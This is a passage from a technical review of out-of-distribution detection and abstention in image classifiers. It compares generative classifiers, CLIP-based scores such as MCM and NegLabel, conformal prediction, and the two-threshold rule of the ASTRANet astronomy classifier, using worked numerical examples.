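As the weight on separating the classes grows, accuracy rises and detection mostly gets worse. At β = 2, the setting Mackowiak and colleagues preferred, the model is 5.7 points less accurate than the ResNet-50. It detected random noise well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its AUROC for snow was only 0.31, which means it tended to score snowy photographs as more typical than clean ones.

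These results do not settle whether characterising classifiers detect unknown classes better than discriminative ones. The corrupted photographs still show known classes, so they have correct labels. Mackowiak and colleagues also did not run a detector on the ResNet-50 for comparison. The generative classifiers had more trouble labelling corrupted photographs than the ResNet-50 did, although their probabilities became less certain on these photographs.

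### Modelling features instead of pixels

To address the likelihood failure, Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a network's features. When the network had been trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods separated photographs from house numbers much better than they had with pixels. In feature space, images with similar content lie close together, so density corresponds more closely to familiarity.

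The ImageNet experiments used networks trained without class labels and tested four OOD collections. With features from DINOv2, the diffusion model averaged an AUROC of 0.932, and the distance to the nearest training examples averaged 0.931. With DINO, an earlier network, the figures were 0.872 and 0.873. With MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, they fell to 0.638 and 0.666. The choice of features therefore mattered far more than the choice between a full density model and a simple distance.

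A second version uses the class labels. Like Davidsson's method, it discriminates first and then characterises. An ordinary classifier chooses the class, and the diffusion model then tests how likely the features are for that class. Ding and colleagues report that this version outperformed most leading methods. But both versions again depend on features that a network learned for another purpose.

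Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, tried to improve the features by making the classifier partly generative. They asked whether a classifier has to be generative to detect OOD inputs, and compared three networks. The first was a standard discriminative classifier. The second produced a distribution over feature vectors for each image and sampled from it. The third did the same but also had to reconstruct the image from the sampled features. For all three, they fitted a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from each class average, as OpenMax does.

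The table shows the share of OOD images rejected by networks trained on pictures of clothing, with thresholds that accepted 95% of known images.

| OOD images | Discriminative | With sampling | With sampling and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 63% | 67% | 91% |
| Japanese characters | 77% | 85% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 39% | 47% | 93% |
| House numbers | 31% | 32% | 89% |

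All three networks classified clothing about equally well, with accuracies between 93.4% and 93.7%, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Reconstruction only slightly improved a score based on the spread of the class probabilities, which rejected 44% of CIFAR-10 photographs without reconstruction and 49% with it. The gain came from the distances, which suggests that reconstruction made the network keep information that classification did not require.

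The answer to their question is still no. When the known images were handwritten digits, the second network rejected 99.9% of clothing pictures and the third 96.6%. Randomly switching off parts of the network during testing and averaging the results also closed some of the gaps. With this addition, the second and third networks trained on clothing both rejected about 95% of digits, but the third rejected 95% of house numbers and the second only 59%. Reconstruction helped most where the discriminative networks had failed badly. All the tests used images from other collections, so they provide little evidence about near OOD inputs. The third network also had one generative model for all the classes, and the separate class descriptions came from the distances.

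Recent work uses diffusion models either to detect OOD inputs or to make outliers for training. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) comes close to classification by synthesis. It trains a diffusion model on authentic printed security patterns, with the printer that produced each one as an extra input, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that a print is OOD. *DUO* (2026) bases detection on two readouts of a diffusion model. *BOOD* (2025) makes outliers by shifting the features of known images until the classifier's label changes, then using a diffusion model to generate new images from the shifted features.

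*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes rare inputs from OOD ones. Rare inputs are another difficulty for generative models, because an unusual member of a known class can have a low density and be flagged as OOD even though it comes from the same source as the training data. Better modelling does not remove these false alarms, since even an exact model would give such an input a low density.

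### Accuracy when conditions change

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report some of the strongest results for generative classifiers, but on a different task, avoiding shortcuts. A shortcut is a property that usually goes with the label without defining it. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, very few of the people with blond hair are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can get most answers right by using gender. Once the shortcut works, training does little to make a discriminative classifier learn more, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the hair.

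For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model that takes the class as an extra input. To test a class, they add random noise to the image, have the model predict that noise given the class, and measure the error. They repeat this with many noise samples and choose the class with the lowest average error. This approximates choosing the class with the highest p(x|y). For text, they used a language model that receives the class before the first word.

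They tested both kinds of classifier under the usual conditions and under a shift. For Camelyon, a collection of tissue images, the shift was to a new hospital. For the other datasets, it was to the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy. FMoW, a collection of satellite images, also had a shift to a later period. The table gives accuracy in percent. The second-to-last column shows the best result among the discriminative methods, which include three designed to counter shortcuts.

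| Data | Usual conditions, standard | Usual conditions, generative | Shift, standard | Shift, best discriminative | Shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

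The generative classifier did best under all five shifts, although its lead on CelebA was only half a point. On CivilComments, it lost almost 11 points under the usual conditions. Larger discriminative networks still did worse, so the size of the diffusion model does not explain the results.

Li and colleagues also compared simple generative and discriminative linear classifiers on artificial data to find out when to expect the advantage. The generative classifier did not use the shortcut when the genuine feature varied little within each class. When they increased that feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier became worse than the discriminative one, both with and without the shift. This may partly explain why results differ between data sets, and why Mackowiak and colleagues found no such advantage on corrupted photographs.

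None of these experiments tested abstention. Every input had a correct label among the known classes, and the classifier always answered. High accuracy does not imply that the likelihoods are suitable for a threshold either, because choosing a label requires only that the correct class has a higher likelihood than the others. Li and colleagues give a construction that makes this clear. Take any other distribution, p_other(x), and mix it into the model of every class in the same proportion:

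λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x), with λ between 0 and 1

The added part is the same for every class, so if the classes are equally common, every label stays the same. But if p_other were a model of house numbers, the classifier would give house numbers a high likelihood under every class. The results do support one premise of characterising, that modelling the whole input captures properties that discriminative training neglects, but it doesn't follow that those properties help to reject unknown classes.

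### The cost in accuracy and computation

Building a full model of each class often reduces accuracy somewhat on known inputs, though Li and colleagues' image results show that it doesn't have to. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. The generative one was 88.1% accurate on unchanged images and the discriminative one 90.8%. The discriminative one was also more accurate under small adversarial changes, but the generative one was more accurate under larger ones. When the changes were as large as those used to train the discriminative classifier, the generative one was 72.3% accurate and the discriminative one 70.2%. Yin used a separate network for each class and notes that this does not scale easily to many classes. Each network learned its class by separating it from the other nine, so the method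 has much in common with one-versus-rest classification, even though it is interpreted as a density model.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) describes generative and hybrid methods as computationally demanding and says they may be unreliable when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes. The amount of computation depends on the design. Mackowiak and colleagues' invertible network needs about twice the computation of a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues' diffusion model has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, and took about three days to train on one graphics processor. To classify an image, they drew 100 noise samples and ran the network on each sample once per class, which takes 200 runs with two classes and would take 100,000 with 1,000. For data with more classes, they kept only the five best candidates after the first 100 samples and drew another 400 for each. They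 still consider the amount of computation impractical.

Modelling features takes much less compute than modelling pixels. Ding and colleagues trained their diffusion model in about 12 minutes and could score 1,500 images per second once another network had computed the features. A model of pixels would also save most of its compute if a discriminative classifier chose the class first, because the generative model would have to test only that class. With 100 noise samples, this takes 100 runs however many classes there are. But the generative model could then reject an input without detecting that it fits another class well.

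## Describing classes in words for vision-language models

All the class descriptions so far came from examples. A vision-language model lets a designer describe a class in words, without collecting any images of it. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another turns text into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of an image and its caption closer in direction and moves those of mismatched pairs apart.

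To build a classifier, the designer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each known class. The classifier picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical CLIP similarities of about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls OOD detection "zero-shot" if it uses no images of the known classes.

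The vector for "cat" describes that class alone, because it stays the same whatever other classes are on the list. But the score that the designer computes from the similarities can still compare the known classes with each other.

### A softmax over the known names

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposed maximum concept matching (MCM). The score is the maximum softmax probability, but the softmax takes the image's similarities to the known classes' names, divided by a temperature τ, instead of logits. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between similarities. Ming and colleagues normally set it to 1. The invented similarities below show what the softmax does when the known classes are cats, airplanes and trucks.

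| Photograph | "cat" | "airplane" | "truck" | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.362 | 0.99999 |
| Fox | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.362 | 0.99999 |
| Teapot | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

The fox photograph is much less similar to "cat" than the cat photograph is, but its similarities to the other two names are lower by the same amount. The softmax cancels this shared difference, as it does in an ordinary classifier, so no threshold on MCM can separate the two photographs. A threshold of 0.25 on the highest similarity would separate them. The softmax does lower the teapot's score, because the teapot matches all three names about equally.

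On real photographs, the softmax usually helps. Ming and colleagues found that unknown images, like the teapot, tend to have nearly equal similarities to every known name, and that the highest similarities of known and unknown images overlap considerably. Jiang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 for the highest similarity and 0.908 for MCM, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and four other collections as OOD data.

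Training on labelled images can improve detection compared with using class names alone, but only with a suitable score. Ming and colleagues trained a new final layer on the image features of a larger CLIP model, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. The softmax probability of the trained classifier had an average FPR95 of 53.7%, worse than the 38.2% for MCM without any training. The energy score of the same classifier did better than both, at 29.4%.

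### Descriptions that separate and descriptions that set a boundary

A designer can describe a class in more detail than its name gives. Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2024), in *Follow-up Differential Descriptions*, point out that the most useful detail depends on the other classes being considered. For example, brown plumage distinguishes a sparrow from a goldfinch but not from a wren, which is also brown. The sparrow's conical bill distinguishes it from the wren.

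The FuDD method first finds the known classes most similar to an image. For each pair of these classes, a large language model writes captions that describe the visible differences between them. FuDD averages the vectors of all the captions for each class and then classifies the image again.

Esfandiarpoor and Bach tested FuDD on 12 data sets. It raised average accuracy by 1.4 points with a smaller CLIP model and by 2.4 points with a larger one, compared with descriptions that a language model wrote for each class separately. Much of the larger model's gain came from one set of satellite images, where accuracy rose by almost 14 points. Without that set, its average gain is about 1.4 points. In a more direct comparison on nine data sets, captions that separated the confusable classes always did better than captions that did not, by between 0.03 and 2.55 points.

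These gains are in choosing among known classes and do not show that FuDD detects unknown ones. Its captions are discriminant descriptions, so they could make detection harder. Suppose that sparrows and wrens are known and goldfinches are not. The caption that best separates the two known birds describes the sparrow's conical bill. A goldfinch also has a conical bill, so this caption would make it look more like a sparrow.

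*Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents CATEX, a method that learns two descriptions of each class for CLIP. Each description is a list of 16 vectors rather than readable words. The method places these vectors before the class name and adjusts them during training, while CLIP itself stays fixed. The first description, the perceptual context, is trained to separate the known classes. The second, the spurious context, marks where the class ends. It is trained to match things that resemble the class without belonging to it, as a panther resembles a cat.

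The method needs no real OOD images to train the second description. It generates artificial feature vectors around each known class and randomly changes parts of the first description. It then keeps only the vectors that match the changed description better than the original. If s is the image's similarity to the first description and s′ its similarity to the second, the score for the class is

r = s × exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s′)]

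A strong match to the second description therefore lowers the score. A softmax over the values of r for all classes gives the final OOD score.

On 100 ImageNet classes, learning only the first description gave an accuracy of 94.12% and an FPR95 of 13.1%. The complete method had the same accuracy, but it lowered FPR95 to 10.3% and raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.978. These gains are modest, but better classification cannot explain them.

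A description that distinguishes a class from those outside the training list should still work when that list changes. To test this, Liu, Fu and colleagues learned descriptions for two separate sets of 100 classes and combined them without further training. The combined classifier had an FPR95 of 13.3%, compared with 25.5% for NPOS, a method that retrains the image encoder with artificial outliers. The combined classifier was also more accurate, at 89.6% compared with 86.2%.

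### Thousands of other names

Davidsson wanted descriptions that distinguish a class from all possible categories. A vision-language model allows an almost literal version of this test, because a name is enough to represent another category. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) generated candidate names for each image. Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, instead uses a fixed list of 10,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary database. Its score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known names, where s is the image's similarity to a name:

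score = Σ exp(s_known/τ) / [Σ exp(s_known/τ) + Σ exp(s_other/τ)]

The table continues the invented example with τ = 0.01 and different lists of other names.

| Other names on the list | Score of the cat | Score of the fox |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 names, each with a similarity of 0.10 to both photographs | 0.99998 | 0.94 |
| The same names and "fox" (0.20 to the cat, 0.29 to the fox) | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
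| The same names and "kitten" (0.30 to the cat, 0.22 to the fox) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The list lowers the fox photograph's score even if it doesn't include "fox", because the weak match to "cat" is now weighed against 10,000 other similarities that do not fall with it. Adding "fox" makes the difference between the two photographs' scores very large. But if the list contains a name such as "kitten", which overlaps with a known class, the cat photograph's score also drops and the two become hard to separate.

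Jiang and colleagues explain the value of a long list by treating each name as a yes/no test. Suppose a known image matches 1% of the names by chance and an unknown image matches 2%. With 100 names, they match one and two on average, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the counts overlap. With 10,000 names, the averages are 100 and 200, and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the counts rarely overlap. This calculation assumes the names are independent, but as the list grows, new names increasingly repeat earlier ones or overlap with known classes.

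On ImageNet, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 43.9% for MCM. The improvement was greatest on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, where FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%. On Places, a collection of scenes, it fell only from 46.2% to 35.6%.

NegLabel also performed better when known classes changed in appearance. With sketches of ImageNet classes as the known inputs, its FPR95 was 27.4%, compared with 70.1% for MCM. NegLabel adds up the similarities to all the known names, so uncertainty about which name is correct does not lower the score. For the same reason, it does not reject ambiguous images.

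These results depend on the list and the wording:

- **Length:** With 1,000 names, FPR95 was 36.1%. It fell to 25.4% with 10,000 and rose again to 31.7% with 50,000.
- **Vocabulary:** With English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, FPR95 was 47.8%, which is worse than MCM. On textures it was 86.7%, about twice as high as with WordNet.
- **Phrase:** With "A photo of a" before each name, FPR95 was 36.8%. The main result uses "The nice", which did best in a comparison on the same OOD collections. More than half of the advantage over MCM therefore came from this change in wording.

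NegLabel limits overlap by selecting the names least similar to the known ones. It also splits them into 100 groups and averages the scores, so that one overlapping name can affect only one group's score. In the example, the cat would then score about 0.995 despite "kitten". But a fox that matched only the name "fox" would still score about 0.99. On average, grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

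Choosing names dissimilar to the known classes tends to leave out those that describe near OOD inputs. With cats among the known classes, "fox" is more likely to be left out than "teapot". NegLabel still did better than MCM in Jiang and colleagues' own tests with similar ImageNet classes. However, *PWLR* (Jia and Wang, 2026) compared the two methods on bird species and pet breeds, using three vision-language models, and NegLabel had the lower AUROC in all six tests.

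A language model could supply the missing names. EOE, a method covered in the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), prompts a language model for categories that look like a known class, such as a horse. *NegAS* (2026) also gets candidate names from a language model, for a system that locates objects in an image. These names can be closer to the known classes, but they are also more likely to overlap with them.

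### Visible cues against a rival

Jia and Wang's method, Pairwise Witness Local Rejection (PWLR), does not try to name the unknown classes. It looks for visible details that support one known class against another:

1. A language model that also accepts images picks five easily confused rivals for each known class. For each rival, it writes short phrases about visible parts of the object that favour the class.
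2. Labelled images of the known classes test the phrases. PWLR keeps a phrase only if it matches images of its class consistently better than images of the rival and of the other classes.
3. For a new image, PWLR keeps the five known classes that match the whole image best. It compares the phrases with nine overlapping or adjacent parts of the image and uses the two best matches for each phrase.
4. The support for a class is its result against its strongest rival. PWLR combines this with the match to the whole image and abstains if no class scores high enough.

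The phrases are discriminative, like FuDD's captions, but PWLR also requires the whole image to fit the class. On three difficult OOD collections, FPR95 was 31.9% with the phrases alone, 18.7% with the whole-image match alone, and 16.4% with both. Evidence that separates known classes therefore detected OOD inputs poorly on its own but improved detection when added to the whole-image match.

The choice of rivals contributed to the gain. On one collection, adding PWLR to NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 21.0% to 17.0%, but only to 19.2% when Jia and Wang shuffled the rivals. The next table gives AUROCs for near OOD inputs, with about half of the species or breeds in each collection held out as unknown.

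| Model and unknown classes | MCM | MCM with PWLR | NegLabel | NegLabel with PWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, pets | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.941 |
| SigLIP2, birds | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| DFN2B, pets | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| DFN2B, birds | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| PE-Core, pets | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| PE-Core, birds | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.893 |

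PWLR improved both scores in every row, but mostly by less than one point. In three of the six rows, NegLabel with PWLR was still worse than MCM alone. Unlike MCM and NegLabel, PWLR also needs labelled images, and it took 164 milliseconds per image compared with 37 for NegLabel.

### Whether the model had already seen the unknown classes

Ming and colleagues define an unknown class as one that is missing from the task's list of names, even if the model saw it in pretraining. This definition suits many uses. For example, a stream survey with 54 insect classes would benefit if the model had already learned about other species from captioned photographs. But success in a test based on this definition shows only that the model can recognise familiar things outside the list, which doesn't establish that it can detect things it has never seen.

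NegLabel depends most directly on this earlier exposure, because the name "fox" helps only if pretraining has linked the word to what foxes look like. Captioned images from the web almost certainly include many of the pets, birds and scenes in these tests, and Jia and Wang report no check for overlap with the pretraining data.

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) provides indirect evidence that pretraining data matters. Among CLIP models with equal accuracy on the known classes, those trained on the WIT dataset detected OOD inputs better than those trained on LAION in three of five test settings. The difference could come from exposure to the unknown classes during pretraining, better captions, or more varied images.

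Exposure does not make near OOD inputs easy to detect either. In Ming and colleagues' test with 200 known bird species, MCM accepted only 7% of images from four unrelated collections at the FPR95 threshold. In Jia and Wang's tests, which used other models and held out half of the species, MCM accepted 44% to 64% of the birds from the held-out species.

To reduce the effect of exposure, Li, Zhang and colleagues propose testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and remote-sensing imagery. Esfandiarpoor and Bach's results suggest that CLIP has learned much less about some of these. With a simple phrase for each class, the larger model classified 93% of pet photographs correctly but only 57% of satellite images. Weak links between words and images would affect both the known names and any list of other names, so detection rates for pets and birds may not hold for specialised images.

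## Choosing the rule and threshold for abstaining

A score leads to a decision only once the designer has set a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs C_e, and passing an input to a person costs C_r. If the most probable class has probability p_max, answering costs (1 − p_max)C_e on average. Abstaining is cheaper when this is more than C_r, so the classifier should abstain when

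p_max < 1 − C_r/C_e

This is Chow's rule, from work in 1970 that Hendrickx and colleagues count among the early studies of classifiers that can abstain. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 0.95, as in the earlier example with classes A and B. Over 1,000 inputs from those classes, a classifier that always answers makes about 23 mistakes, which are as bad as 455 abstentions. With the 0.95 threshold, it abstains about 100 times and makes about 3 mistakes, which together are as bad as about 162 abstentions. If a wrong label were only twice as bad as abstaining, the threshold would be 0.5 and the classifier would never abstain, because one of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

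The rule needs accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. If the threshold is between 0.90 and 0.97, an overconfident network that assigns a probability of 0.97 to labels that are correct 90% of the time will answer when it should abstain. An error that leaves the probability on the correct side of the threshold does not change the decision.

Chow's rule handles ambiguity, but it assumes that every input belongs to a known class. At x = 20, the probability of B is almost exactly 1, so no practical threshold makes the classifier abstain. The same reasoning still works when inputs may belong to an unknown class. If the probability of this is u, the label is correct with probability (1 − u)p_max, which replaces p_max in the rule. When p_max is close to 1 and an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the classifier should abstain once u exceeds 5%. But calculating u requires knowing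 how common unknown inputs are and what they look like, and the training data contain no information about either.

### A separate test for each class

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, avoid estimating u by testing each known class on its own. They use conformal prediction, a method that compares a new input with held-out examples to decide which labels are plausible:

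1. Divide the training examples of each class into two parts, and build a description of the class from the first part.
2. Measure how well each of the n examples in the second part fits the description.
3. Measure the fit of the new input, and compute its conformal p-value for the class:

   p-value = (number of held-out examples that fit as badly or worse + 1) / (n + 1)

4. Return every class whose p-value is at least α, a level that the designer chooses.

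Suppose a class has 99 held-out examples and two of them fit as badly as the new input or worse. The p-value is 3/100, so the method excludes the class at the 5% level. If the method returns two labels, the input fits both classes and is ambiguous. If it returns none, the input fits no known class and may be novel.

The method wrongly excludes a true known class at most 5% of the time. In this example, a true member of the class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the held-out examples. Only the four worst places give a p-value below 5%, so the chance of a wrong exclusion is at most 4%. With fewer than 20 held-out examples, the p-value can never fall below 5%, so the method can never exclude the class.

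This argument holds for any distribution of the features, but it requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new input is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the same condition for the standard guarantee. Images from a new camera violate this condition because they differ systematically from the held-out ones.

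The guarantee does not cover the detection of unknown classes. A description that accepted every input would satisfy it, since it would never exclude the true class. A better description does not change the guarantee and helps only by rejecting more of the inputs that do not belong.

The choice of α also affects what an empty result means. The table shows the method applied to classes A and B, assuming there are enough held-out examples to make the p-values nearly exact.

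| x | p-value for A | p-value for B | Labels at α = 5% | Labels at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 | 1 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.046 | none | A and B |
| 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 | none | none |

With a 5% threshold, the accepted range for A ends at 1.96 and the range for B begins at 2.04. The most ambiguous input, x = 2, falls between them and gets no label, the same result as for x = 20. With a 1% threshold, the ranges overlap and x = 2 gets both labels. An empty result is therefore a reliable sign of novelty only if the ranges are wide enough to leave no gaps between neighbouring classes.

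A single label can also be less trustworthy than the guarantee suggests, because the p-values ignore how common each class is. Suppose A is 100 times as common as B. At x = 3, the p-value is 0.003 for A and 0.32 for B, so the method returns only B, even though the input has about a 65% probability of belonging to A. Chow's rule would abstain here, so this method, like Davidsson's, benefits from an added minimum probability.

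Hechtlinger and colleagues contrast their method with conformal methods that use p(y|x) and return every class whose probability exceeds a cut-off. Those methods are most likely to return nothing when all the classes are equally probable, even though every label is then plausible. With a cut-off of 0.4, an input whose three classes each have probability 0.33 gets no label, while x = 20 still gets the single label B.

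They tested their method on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, estimating a separate density for each class in the feature space of a trained network. Choosing the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72% of images, compared with 79% for the network. The method returned no label for any of 100 images of random noise, even at an α of 1%. It returned none for 11 abstract paintings at an α of 50%, and none for a photograph of a boxing match once α reached 55%.

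The noise result shows that the method can reject inputs very different from photographs. The other two results are weak evidence, because an α of 50% lets the method exclude the true class of a known image half the time. At that level, it returned an average of 2.7 labels per ImageNet image and no label for about 25% of the images, a false-alarm rate too high for most applications.

### When a detection guarantee is possible

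The class-wise method can limit false alarms using only known examples. Guaranteeing that a detector catches a given share of unknown inputs requires information about those inputs, because the detector may be unable to distinguish an unknown class from a known one. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) provides such a guarantee for problems like the stream survey, where the designer has two samples. One contains only known classes. The other is unlabelled and contains both known and unknown classes. The designer must also know the share θ of the second sample that belongs to unknown classes, or at least an upper limit on θ.

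For any threshold, let F₀ be the share of known inputs with anomaly scores at or below it, F_m the share of the unlabelled sample, and F_a the share of unknown inputs. The unlabelled sample is a mixture, so

F_m = (1 − θ)F₀ + θF_a

F_a = [F_m − (1 − θ)F₀] / θ

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled insects belong to unknown species, and at some threshold the detector accepts 93% of the known sample and 84.2% of the unlabelled sample. The estimated fraction of unknown insects it accepts is then F_a = (0.842 − 0.9 × 0.93)/0.1 = 0.05, and it raises false alarms on 7% of known insects. The designer chooses the highest threshold that keeps the estimate of F_a at or below the target.

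This calculation magnifies errors. If chance raised the measured 84.2% to 85.2%, the estimated share of missed insects would triple to 15%. The required sample size therefore grows roughly with 1/θ². Suppose the designer aims to miss 5% of unknown inputs and wants to be 95% confident of missing no more than 10%. Each sample must then contain about 7,900 inputs if θ is 50%, 315,000 if it is 10%, and 35 million if it is 1%, according to the theorem of Liu and colleagues.

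In practice, smaller samples may be enough. On artificial data with a target detection rate of 98%, the average rate was 97.5% when each sample had 10,000 inputs and θ was 10%. When θ was 1%, the average was 93% with samples of 10,000 and 71% with samples of 100.

The guarantee holds for any detector when θ is known, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. If the scores could not distinguish known from unknown inputs at all, detecting 95% of unknown inputs would mean flagging 95% of known ones. On six standard data sets with a target of 95%, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

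If the designer knows only an upper limit on θ, the guarantee still holds provided that known inputs tend to get lower anomaly scores than the unlabelled ones. But a loose limit can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated θ by at most one percentage point, false alarm rates rose by 1 to 34 points, while detection improved by only 1 to 5. They had no way to estimate θ that was certain not to understate it.

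Future unknown inputs must also come from the same source as those in the unlabelled sample, although their share may change. This is plausible for repeated surveys of similar streams, but not when an attacker invents a new kind of input.

### More classes, more ways to fit

An unknown input escapes the class-wise method if it fits any one of the descriptions. If each description independently accepts it with probability a, the chance that at least one of K descriptions accepts it is

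1 − (1 − a)ᴷ

If a is 1%, this chance is 10% for 10 classes, 42% for the 54 insect classes and 63% for 100 classes. With 1,000 classes, at least one description almost certainly accepts the input. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 100 classes, each description may accept only about one in 2,000 unknown inputs.

Real descriptions are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. If all 100 descriptions accept the same 1% of unknown inputs, the classifier as a whole also accepts 1%, but if each accepts a different 1%, the classifier accepts all of them. The formula still shows why a description that looks strict on its own may be too permissive in a classifier with many classes.

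Davidsson's two-stage scheme reduces the problem by testing only the class that the discriminative classifier chose. If that choice were unrelated to how well the input fits the class, the chance of accepting an unknown input would stay at 1% for any number of classes. In practice, the classifier tends to choose a class that the input resembles, so the chance is higher. If it always chose the class with the best fit, testing only that class would be no stricter than testing all of them. The scheme helps when an unknown input fits the description of another class but not the chosen one.

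*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest class. ASTRANet sorts transients, which are short-lived astronomical events such as supernovae, into seven classes using their spectra (the brightness at each wavelength). The unknown test inputs were 289 spectra from 11 rare types. The distance to the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.851 for the distance to the nearest of the seven classes.

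This difference is in the expected direction but small, and the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap. A distance to the average of all training spectra, which ignores the classes, reached 0.874. With only seven classes, an unknown input has few chances to fit one by accident, so the comparison does not test the effect where it should matter most, which is with many classes.

Testing only the predicted class also changes the guarantee. Sasli and colleagues compare each new spectrum with held-out spectra that received the same predicted label, whatever their true class. Setting α to 5% then limits the false-alarm rate to 5% among known spectra with that predicted label.

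In small groups, the share of known inputs flagged can still far exceed α. At an α of 2.5%, the detector flagged 21% of the known spectra that the classifier had labelled as tidal disruption events, in which a black hole tears a star apart. Sasli and colleagues attribute this to having only 42 spectra with that label for calibration, though chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

### Separate thresholds for confidence and anomaly

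ASTRANet uses two scores and gives each its own threshold. Confidence is the highest class probability, averaged over six networks. The anomaly score combines 16 measures, most of them distances or densities in feature space. The proposed rule is:

- If the anomaly score is above its threshold, flag the spectrum as a possible discovery, whatever the confidence.
- Otherwise, if confidence is below its threshold, abstain and send the spectrum to a person.
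- Otherwise, return the predicted class.

Confidence alone is not enough to decide when to abstain. The classifier labelled 10 of the 11 spectra of blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth) as cataclysmic variables, a type of double star, with an average confidence of 0.79. For one of these spectra, the six networks gave the wrong label an average probability of 92.7%, and their predictions largely agreed. The spectrum's anomaly score had a conformal p-value of 4.6%, just low enough to flag it at the 5% level.

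On known spectra, confidence was better than the anomaly score at finding the classifier's mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.895 compared with 0.830. But it was worse at detecting the rare types, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.88 for the best single distance measure. These results support using both scores.

Sasli and colleagues also measured how often the two thresholds reject the same inputs, using 3,396 test spectra from the known classes. They dropped the least confident spectra and counted how many of the dropped spectra had anomaly scores below the threshold. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all test spectra that fail both tests.

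| Least confident spectra dropped | Accuracy on the rest | Dropped spectra below the anomaly threshold | All spectra failing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.0% | 66.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 80.7% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 97.2% | 84.9% | 4.5% |

The anomaly test did not flag 72% of the 10% least confident spectra. Sasli and colleagues conclude that the two tests reject substantially different spectra. This is true of the spectra rejected for low confidence, but less so of those flagged as anomalous. The anomaly threshold is set to flag about 5% of known spectra. If it flags that share of the test set, more than half of these false alarms are also among the 10% least confident spectra, and about nine in ten are among the 30% least confident. The table covers only known classes, so it does not show the overlap for unknown ones.

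ASTRANet's detection rates depend heavily on having examples of the rare types to train on. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the full system detected 82.4% of the rare spectra. Each spectrum was scored by a detector that had not been trained on it but had usually been trained on others of the same type. Detection fell to 34.3% when the program that combines the 16 measures was trained on rare spectra but the networks were not. The six distance measures, averaged without any training on rare spectra, detected 29.8%, which is the most relevant figure for a type of event that nobody has seen before.

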